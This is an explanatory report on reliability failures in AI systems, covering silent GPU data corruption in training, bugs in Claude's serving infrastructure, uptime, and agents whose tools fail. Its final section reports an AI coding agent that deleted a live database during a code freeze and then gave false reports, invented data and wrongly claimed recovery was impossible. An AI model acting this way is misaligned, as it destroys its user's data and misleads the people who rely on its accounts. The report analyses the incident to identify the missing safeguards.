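Early large runs relied on people to handle faults. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, its engineers kept a logbook, which the company published. The run used 992 GPUs, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Each time, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and continued from the last checkpoint. When the training error suddenly climbed, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the model.

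Two years later, software handled most of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, or about one every 3.1 hours. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Including stops for planned maintenance shortens the interval to 2.78 hours, which *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes as the interval between hardware failures.

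How often to save a checkpoint is a trade-off. Suppose saving takes C minutes and a failure comes every M minutes on average. Saving every T minutes uses up a share C/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another T/(2M). The total,

C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when T = √(2CM). If saving takes one minute and failures come every 180 minutes, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 11% of the time. Restarts that last ten minutes would add almost 6%.

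These losses grow with the number of GPUs. With 100,000 equally reliable GPUs instead of 16,000, a failure would come about every 29 minutes. By the same rough estimate, saving and repeated work would take up 26% of the time and restarts 35%. *SPARe* (2026) proposes using redundant computation to keep a run going through failures on systems of that size. The method aims to keep training available more than 90% of the time, but its computing overhead is two to three times when the redundancy is high, which would be worth considering only if restarts wasted a lot of time.

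### GPUs that miscalculate

A checkpoint only helps if engineers know that something went wrong, and when. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without any error signal, and the run may save the corrupted values in one checkpoint after another. Meta attributed only 6 of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count excludes corruption that didn't stop the run.

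Zheng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, studied 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Thirteen had disturbed real training runs, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The GPUs had lasting defects rather than soft errors, which are temporary.

Most of the defects developed while the GPUs were in use. Tests before deployment found 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% about a year after deployment. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began to miscalculate, it usually got worse.

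Error-correcting memory did not catch these faults because they occurred in the circuits that do the arithmetic. Temperatures, clock speeds and counts of memory errors looked normal. Standard tests, which make a GPU repeat demanding calculations and check the results, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

The tests missed faulty GPUs because many made mistakes only with particular operations, number formats or ranges of values. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that got matrix multiplications wrong. All four were correct in the two 16-bit formats tested, but each was wrong in at least one of the 32-bit and 64-bit formats. When the researchers repeated the failed calculations, some GPUs made the mistake every time and others about once in 100 million tries.

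Engineers reasonably looked for software bugs first, because hardware faults are rare. In one case, a corrupted operation left the program with conflicting counts of how many tokens each expert in a mixture-of-experts model should receive. The program crashed a few lines later, in correct code, so the error message pointed the engineers to the wrong place.

In another case, the training error jumped, and engineers ran the same stretch of training ten times from one checkpoint. The first two runs had similar jumps, and the next two had none. Four of the remaining six had jumps, but at different steps. A programming mistake would normally show up at the same point every time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Zheng and colleagues report that investigations like this one often took days or weeks.

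### Exact replay

ByteDance's remedy, a program called SDCHunter, repeats the work that went wrong and compares the results from different GPUs. The comparison only works if healthy GPUs produce identical results, down to the last bit. They normally don't, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

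In a large cluster, a broken network card can change the order in which machines add up their gradients, and so can using a different number of machines. In one test, training on 64 GPUs instead of 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

Engineers had long accepted variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues made training at ByteDance deterministic by fixing the order of every sum and message and reusing the same random numbers. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

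To find a defective GPU, SDCHunter divides the groups into two halves and gives both the same text. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass from one stage of the model to the next. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, a set of healthy machines repeats the work to show which half is wrong. This takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes without the suspect machines within an hour. Engineers then replay the faulty step on the removed machines, layer by layer, until they find the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it.

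Monitoring every operation all the time is impractical, because checking each result added 684% to the running time. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring also made the errors rarer, and so harder to catch, probably because it changed the timing inside the chip.

SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. It detected 91% of the faults they injected. It also detected every confirmed defective GPU in the records of real runs, but this is weaker evidence because those records could not include defective GPUs that nobody had confirmed.

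### Checking while training runs

Engineers start a replay only after something looks wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, another system used at ByteDance, which looks for errors during normal training.

One of AEGIS's methods uses computations that training already does twice. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all would take too much memory, so developers often discard many of them and compute them again. If training is deterministic, the two results should be identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints.

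AEGIS also checks sums that must agree. In a transformer, each output of the attention step mixes information from different tokens in shares that add up to 1. Suppose one output takes shares of 0.7 and 0.3 from two tokens, and another takes 0.2 and 0.8. If the gradients arriving at the two outputs are 10 and 20, the first token receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 11, and the second receives 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 19. The gradients total 30 before and after this step. An error in the shares usually makes the two totals differ.

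Results stored in bf16 contain so much rounding error that it can hide a real fault from such checks. Lei and colleagues therefore add up the numbers inside the chip while they are still in a 32-bit format. In their tests, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for checks on the bf16 results to detect them equally well. When a sum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other GPUs.

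AEGIS found 18 cases of corruption on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86%. Fifteen of the cases had caused no visible problem.

ByteDance's record is one of the few on AI faults that include how much computing time the faults were counted over. Pan and colleagues found that most leave this out. ByteDance had 18 cases in 35 million GPU-hours, which is about one every eight days for a run on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models. Thirteen of ByteDance's cases came in the first half of the period, and Lei and colleagues attribute the later decline to the removal of faulty GPUs.

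The manufacturer's tests took hours and caught only two of eight machines that had produced corruption. AEGIS caught all eight in repeated training runs, though none of its methods did so alone. The comparison slightly favors AEGIS, since all eight machines had passed similar manufacturer's tests before ByteDance started using them. In production, other checks found one more faulty GPU, with errors in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

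Every case AEGIS found in production could be reproduced on the same GPU. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later. Restarting is therefore a poor remedy for this kind of fault unless engineers also remove the GPU.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

A wrong number in training doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for miscalculating. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both.

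When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on faulty and healthy machines, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. The drift was about equally fast on most of the faulty machines, although some miscalculated millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues think that the errors only pushed training onto a different path, and that most of the drift then came from training's sensitivity to small changes.

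A training run that diverges from the correct one can still produce an equally good model. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, that is, trained it further for a particular task. On a set of reading questions, the models from most of the faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of the answers. Changing only the order of the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers.

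In one severe exception, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late to recover, and the finished model got none of the reading questions right, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right. On some other machines the loss jumped in the middle of fine-tuning and then recovered, so the harm came from the timing of the error. The machine that produced the failed model produced ordinary models on two other tasks.

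Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Simulating the faults let them control where errors occurred. Most faults in the forward pass had little lasting effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did more harm because they corrupted the gradients used to update the weights.

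The method of adjusting the weights can prolong the damage. A widely used method, Adam, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by about

η × m/√v,

where η sets the overall size of the changes. One enormous gradient can make v infinite, and from then on the weight doesn't move. In one of the simulated runs, training stalled completely for this reason.

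Developers usually prevent this by clipping, which shrinks all gradients in proportion if their combined size exceeds a limit. But if the combined size is infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero. The step then discards every GPU's work, and the optimizer updates the weights using only its averages from earlier steps.

Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault into a training run about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps. The final loss matched what a fault-free run had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. They then added a program that repeated the latest step whenever the size of the weight updates changed abruptly. This restored the fault-free loss and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the fault off during each repetition, whereas a GPU with a lasting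 defect might make the same error again. Their fault rate was also far above anything reported for real clusters. In a shorter test with about one fault per 1,000 steps, the faults did not measurably worsen the loss.

A visible jump in the loss does not reliably predict lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) corrupted the results of different parts of a transformer and measured the largest change in loss and the change that remained at the end. Most faults in the forward pass caused a jump that soon faded. Forward-pass faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which tokens the model attends to, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end. The experiments used small models and heavy faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, so the ranking of the parts is more informative than the size of the damage.

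In the backward pass, the damage depended more on how small the gradients were than on which part of the model had the fault. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent 107 in bf16, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth digit from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times as large. If the developer first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The fourth digit is now a 1, and flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less harm. The program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it changes the weights, so the scaling has no effect when there is no fault.

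This scaling takes little compute and seems to work well against small faults. When Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at a time in a model with about a billion weights, scaling alone reduced the final change in loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. It doesn't help with the highest exponent bit, which remains 0, but a flip there produces a number so large that a program can easily detect it.

Training's tolerance of errors lets a run continue for months on thousands of imperfect GPUs, but it also makes the errors harder to find. In one test, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in training by up to 10%. The loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. When they injected faults and watched only the loss, they noticed 16% of the faults, on average 127 steps late. Developers watch the loss because it shows whether the model is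 learning, but a model can learn quite well from slightly wrong numbers.

### Computing everything twice

Checksums are suited to matrix multiplication, but errors first appeared in ordinary matrix multiplications on only about 17% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results is a more complete check. As on the Swedish railways, detecting a disagreement is enough, because training can stop and repeat the step.

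Plain duplication doubles the amount of computing, so developers of large models have avoided it. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced the extra computing by using the recomputed activations as the second result wherever possible. It also moved much of the other checking into periods when a GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs. Every calculation still ran twice, but training was only 3% to 14% slower than without protection.

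Park and colleagues tested their system on up to 32 GPUs, so its overhead on thousands is uncertain. The system also does both calculations on the same GPU, so it could miss an error if a defective circuit gave the same wrong answer twice. AEGIS's recomputation checks could miss this kind of common-cause failure too. The defects that Lei and colleagues observed were erratic, so two identical mistakes may be rare. Ma and colleagues suggest a safer but more expensive arrangement, in which spare machines repeat the work of a different group at each step.

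### When the program is wrong

AEGIS also caught a bug in part of the training software, which read invalid data and wrote numbers to the wrong place in memory, so the recomputed results no longer matched. Most bugs would pass this kind of check, because a buggy program on healthy hardware gives the same wrong result both times.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that looks for silent bugs. It observes training programs that work correctly, derives rules from them, such as that copies of a weight on different GPUs must stay equal, and checks new runs against these rules. A bug broke that rule during the training of BLOOM-176B, an open language model from 2022, and the copies drifted apart without an error message. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real bugs, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step.

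Such rules can show that a program isn't carrying out training properly, but are less likely to reveal that it is training the model towards the wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI researchers made this kind of mistake in an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. People compared samples of text, and a second model learned from their choices to give new text a score, called a reward. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to write text with higher rewards.

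While reorganising the code used to train GPT-2 on human ratings, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the texts that people liked least. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep GPT-2 close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Because raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, GPT-2 soon produced only sexually explicit text.

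A random error in the gradient pushes the weights in a different direction each time, and later steps can correct much of it. The reversed sign pushed them in the same wrong direction at every step, so the text became worse as the training worked better. A fault-tolerant training system would have protected this run like any other, and every checkpoint after the change would have contained a model trained towards the wrong goal.

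The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only once it had finished. Since this was an experiment, they could correct the sign and train again. They also suggested letting the people who rate the texts stop the training, an idea taken from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

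## Three small bugs in the servers that run Claude, August and September 2025

After training, a developer copies the model to servers that answer the public's requests. A fault in those servers can spoil answers even if every weight in the model is correct. This happened to Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic, in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. The figures come from Anthropic because outsiders can't see how its servers handle requests.

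Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own adjustments to run Claude quickly, so engineers have to check any change on all three.

### Wrong servers and stray characters

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers that gave its Sonnet 4 model a context window of a million tokens. On 5 August, a bug began sending some short requests to these servers, which answered them less well. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers unintentionally sent more short requests to the million-token servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

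About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests were not independent, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server usually stayed there. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another, while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were much less affected.

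On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers removed the setting on 2 September. On 4 September, a month after the routing bug appeared, they deployed a fix for it, and they needed another two weeks to apply the fix everywhere.

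### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It affected the step in which the server chooses the next token.

Claude gives each possible next token a probability. To avoid nonsense, the server discards the least likely tokens, keeping just enough of the most probable ones for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then picks one of the remaining tokens at random according to their probabilities. The model is spread over many chips, so the server has to compare probabilities held on different chips.

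In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the server chooses each token, and at zero the server should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

By August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats. Claude's probabilities were in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token were therefore running at different precisions.

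A simplified example shows how this can make a token disappear. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4305. Near that value, bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, and the nearest one is 0.4297. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4305 and another, using bf16, keeps only tokens that reach it, the second step discards the top token because 0.4297 is below 0.4305.

On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the disagreement, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. It saves time by accepting mistakes among the least likely candidates, which normally do little harm. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, losing the last one raises the chance of choosing the first from 90% to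 about 91%.

The compiler bug sometimes made the method drop the first token instead. The other three would then have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the server would usually choose a token that should have appeared 6% of the time.

The bug occurred only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes, meaning the number of requests the chips process together. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. The results also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools, much as heavy monitoring made some of ByteDance's defective GPUs miscalculate less often.

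The workaround had masked the compiler bug by accident, so the engineers had no reason to expect trouble when they removed it.

Anthropic confirmed the bug only in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. The same bug could also explain complaints about Opus 3, and engineers withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they couldn't reproduce the bug there. They then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which slowed the models much less than it once had. Anthropic had been risking errors from an approximate method for what was by then a small gain in speed.

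### Why the bugs went unnoticed

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. The servers hadn't crashed, and their answers arrived in the normal format. The company tested changes before release with benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users, but none of these revealed the problem.

Chance variation can easily hide a loss of this size. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 benchmark questions correctly. Chance alone will typically shift its score by about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and all of those answers were wrong, the average score would fall by 0.64 points. Detecting such a drop reliably would take about 60,000 questions for each version of the system. A benchmark run on a correctly configured test server would not detect the routing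 bug at all.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so one badly chosen token does not necessarily spoil the final answer. As in training, this tolerance makes faults harder to detect.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. They protect users by limiting when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

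A program can often check each result of a conventional service against a specification. If a bank moves $50 between two accounts, for example, one balance must fall by $50 and the other must rise by the same amount. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether Claude's advice is as good as usual. Two working servers may also answer the same question differently, because each chooses tokens at random.

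However, parts of Claude's service have clear specifications. A short request should go to a server for short requests, and a list of the most probable tokens should include the top one. Engineers could have tested both rules without judging Claude's answers, although the second test would have needed to cover the batch sizes that triggered the bug. These failures are weak evidence that learned systems can't be protected, because much of the missing protection was ordinary software testing.

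Small bugs can have large effects in conventional services too. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) describes a bug in how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, generated a file for managing bots. The bug took down thousands of sites, but the failure was obvious.

### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers customers use, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Continuous checks would probably have caught the routing bug at its peak. When the bug affected only 0.8% of requests, they would have needed a very large number of questions to detect it, so checking directly where requests went would have been more useful.

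Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting problems. Users had noticed the loss of quality before the company's tests detected it, and their specific examples had helped engineers isolate the causes.

### The pattern returns

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes six weeks of user complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes the problems to three overlapping changes, this time in the programming tool and related products, not in the servers that run the models.

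On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately gave up some answer quality to reduce long waits by lowering the default amount of reasoning. It reversed the change on 7 April because users preferred better answers.

Another change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour. The program should have cleared Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept editing code while losing the record of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

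The last change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final answer. It passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic removed the instruction after it ran a broader set of evaluations and one of them showed a 3% drop.

The independent developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". As in 2025, users noticed the loss of quality first, and Anthropic's evaluations initially missed it. Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and by testing changes to instructions more broadly.

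OpenAI has had similar trouble with its programming tool, Codex. After complaints in autumn 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large cause. The team did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), by an outside developer, says the investigation missed another fault, which shipped on 1 October and remained until the developer reported it in January.

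Users complained again in May 2026, this time about GPT-5.5. The head of Codex wrote that "systems are healthy" while his team investigated. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, joked that such complaints sometimes mean only that people have got used to a model and want more. That does happen, but *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that the head of Codex soon acknowledged two bugs from the previous 48 hours. If so, OpenAI found the cause much faster than Anthropic had in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was giving some customers incomplete or malformed answers. *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (IsDown, 2026) reports that the problem lasted about 10.5 hours.

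The evidence about Google is much weaker. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected online forum complaints about Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and a new Claude model. Such complaints can't show whether a service has a fault or people dislike a new model.

### Uptime

Outages get a much faster response. On 28 April 2026, Claude's website became unavailable and many requests from other programs failed. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation within seven minutes and that the outage lasted 78 minutes.

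Companies usually summarise outages as uptime, the percentage of time a service is available. A common target of 99.9% allows 8.8 hours of outage a year. A stricter target of 99.999% allows about five minutes, the same as the relaxed 1994 limit for the US air traffic control system.

Claude has fallen well short of both. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls Claude's spring availability figure substandard for business services. The table combines that figure with Anthropic's figures published in June (Anthropic, 2026) and August (Anthropic, 2026) and OpenAI's figures for the winter (OpenAI, 2026). "API" means the connection that lets other companies' programs use a model.

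| Service | Period | Uptime | Outage per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 83 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 hours |
| Claude website | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 103 hours |
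| Claude website | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 hours |

The companies' figures may not be comparable. OpenAI averages over all its models, customer tiers and types of error, so a serious failure of one model may barely change its figure. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* counts a service as available only when its provider has no open incident, which gives 90-day figures of 73% for ChatGPT and 80% for Claude. That measure is too harsh, since a small billing problem counts as much as a total outage. It also gives lower figures to companies that report more of their problems. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (Tomas, 2026) counted 24 reported incidents that month at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and none for Google's Gemini.

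Low uptime can have causes other than brittle software. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links the growing number of outages to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic's separate service for government had a reported uptime of 100% in the 90 days to 26 August, although it may carry much less traffic.

Uptime also leaves out most silent failures, because a server that returns a poor answer still counts as available. If Anthropic had counted every misrouted request in early August 2025 as a failure, the misrouting bug alone would have limited Sonnet 4's uptime to 99.2%, equivalent to 70 hours of outage a year.

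## Software agents whose tools fail

When a chatbot gives a poor answer, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent takes the next action itself. If a customer asks an airline's agent for an earlier flight, the agent might find one through the booking program and then use another program to charge the difference. Each step consists of calling a tool and reading the result, and the tool can fail at any step.

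Tools usually fail in mundane ways. The booking program may respond too late, reject a request because it has received too many, or return only half a list. After an update, it may require "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number". *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test that injects such faults, separates those that a retry can fix from those that it can't. A retry can work after a timeout or a dropped connection, but not after the provider has suspended the account.

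*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also tests silent faults, in which the tool returns a wrong but plausible result in the correct format. If the booking program returns the price for the wrong day, the agent gets no signal to try again.

### How errors add up over long tasks

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is 0.004%.

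If the agent or a program around it detects and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 is left with an unrepaired error, and the share of 100-step tasks the agent completes rises to 90%. But errors that go undetected can't be repaired. If half the errors are silent and nine in ten of the others are repaired, 0.55% of steps still go wrong, and the agent completes 58% of its 100-step tasks.

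This calculation treats every step as equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this and focuses on errors at key tokens. If only ten of the 100 steps are critical, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without any repairs. Agents also recover from some mistakes unaided, as Rubey and colleagues saw in their runs with corrupted weights. But one early misreading can spoil every step that relies on it. The formula shows why long tasks are hard, but it poorly predicts how often a particular agent will finish one.

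### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. The second, from τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

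Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. An overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

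Part of this gap comes from the way the researchers define consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.04 on that task. Most people would still prefer the newer model, at least if they check its work. The low score seems fair for work that nobody checks, where three successes in five is hardly better than none.

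The agents scored close to the maximum when tools failed, but this test was mild. The researchers' program interfered with 20% of calls, then usually retried them itself before the agent saw a problem. Its three retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that still failed was

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%. Incomplete, malformed and empty replies made up only a tenth of the faults, so they reached the agent in about 0.2% of calls. The high scores therefore say little about what an agent does when a tool stays broken or returns bad data. Rewording the instructions, which no retry could hide, caused more trouble for several models.

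Fault tolerance is hard to measure because an agent may never call the tool that the experimenters have broken. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), missing tools affected only 71% of the runs in which they were planned, and renamed parameters only 74%. The researchers excluded the unaffected runs from their analysis. If they had included them, an agent that failed every time it encountered one of these faults could still have appeared to tolerate the fault in more than a quarter of runs.

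Other tests gave less encouraging results than Rabanser and colleagues' near-perfect scores. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that intercepts tools' replies to an agent and alters characters, words or data types in them. It concludes that larger models do not tolerate faults better. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that making an agent reflect on its mistakes does not make it recover reliably. It also reports that in ReliabilityBench, a self-reflecting agent coped worse with combined disturbances than a simpler one. The paper proposes a monitor that bases recovery on what the tools actually returned.

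On the evidence so far, reliability has improved more slowly than capability, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Rule-breaking is one exception, as the newest models violated the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### 385 real faults

In fault-injection studies, researchers choose the faults and observe how agents respond. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, instead studied faults that developers had encountered. They collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source projects, sampled 385 faults and sorted them into 34 types.

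The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned the surrounding infrastructure, such as software libraries, operating systems and error handling. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its inputs and memory, and 62 its tools and connections to other services. (These counts add up to 370, not 385.) Mismatched data formats were the most common cause, behind 28% of the faults with a listed cause. In one case, a program crashed because a function returned nothing where the next part required a pair of values. Changes in outside software caused another 22%.

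Many of these faults could occur in any program that relies on other people's software. Agents are more prone to format mismatches because a language model produces loosely structured text, while the programs that receive it accept only exact formats. Checking the data as it passes between them is an old precaution that takes little effort.

In 47 cases the fault was in the code meant to handle failures. MindsDB, a database tool for AI applications, hid errors that occurred while it deleted data. An agent that relied on it could have carried on as if the deletion had worked.

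The sample probably contains too few silent failures, because a plausible wrong answer, unlike a crash, leaves no error message. Only 24 reports described odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 84% said the list covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted failures of meaning added. The counts also can't show how often agents fail, because they don't account for how much the agents were used.

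### A deleted database

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building a web application around a list of business contacts with Replit, a service that builds software from a user's descriptions. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware.

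The trigger was apparently just that some database queries had come back empty. A programmer who saw this might check the connection or ask a colleague, but the agent ran a destructive command. Lemkin said it then produced false reports and invented user data (SFist, 2025), and told him that recovery was impossible. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a report reposted on a university blog.

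When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such an account afterwards and can get it wrong, as it did about the recovery. The missing safeguards are easier to establish:

- **A separate copy for development.** The agent was working on an unfinished application with access to the live data.
- **Limited permissions.** The freeze was only an instruction to the model. A database account without the right to delete would have refused the command, whatever the agent wrote.
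- **Approval outside the agent.** Lemkin had told the agent to show him all changes first, but nothing forced it to wait for his answer.
- **A visible way to restore the data.** A backup helps less if its owner has to ask the agent whether it exists.

None of these safeguards requires a better language model. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced separate databases and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Rabanser and colleagues think testing the agent with reworded instructions and analysing how severe its errors were could have revealed the danger beforehand. They may be right, but a permission limit would have worked even if nobody had foreseen this mistake.

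### Retrying and undoing

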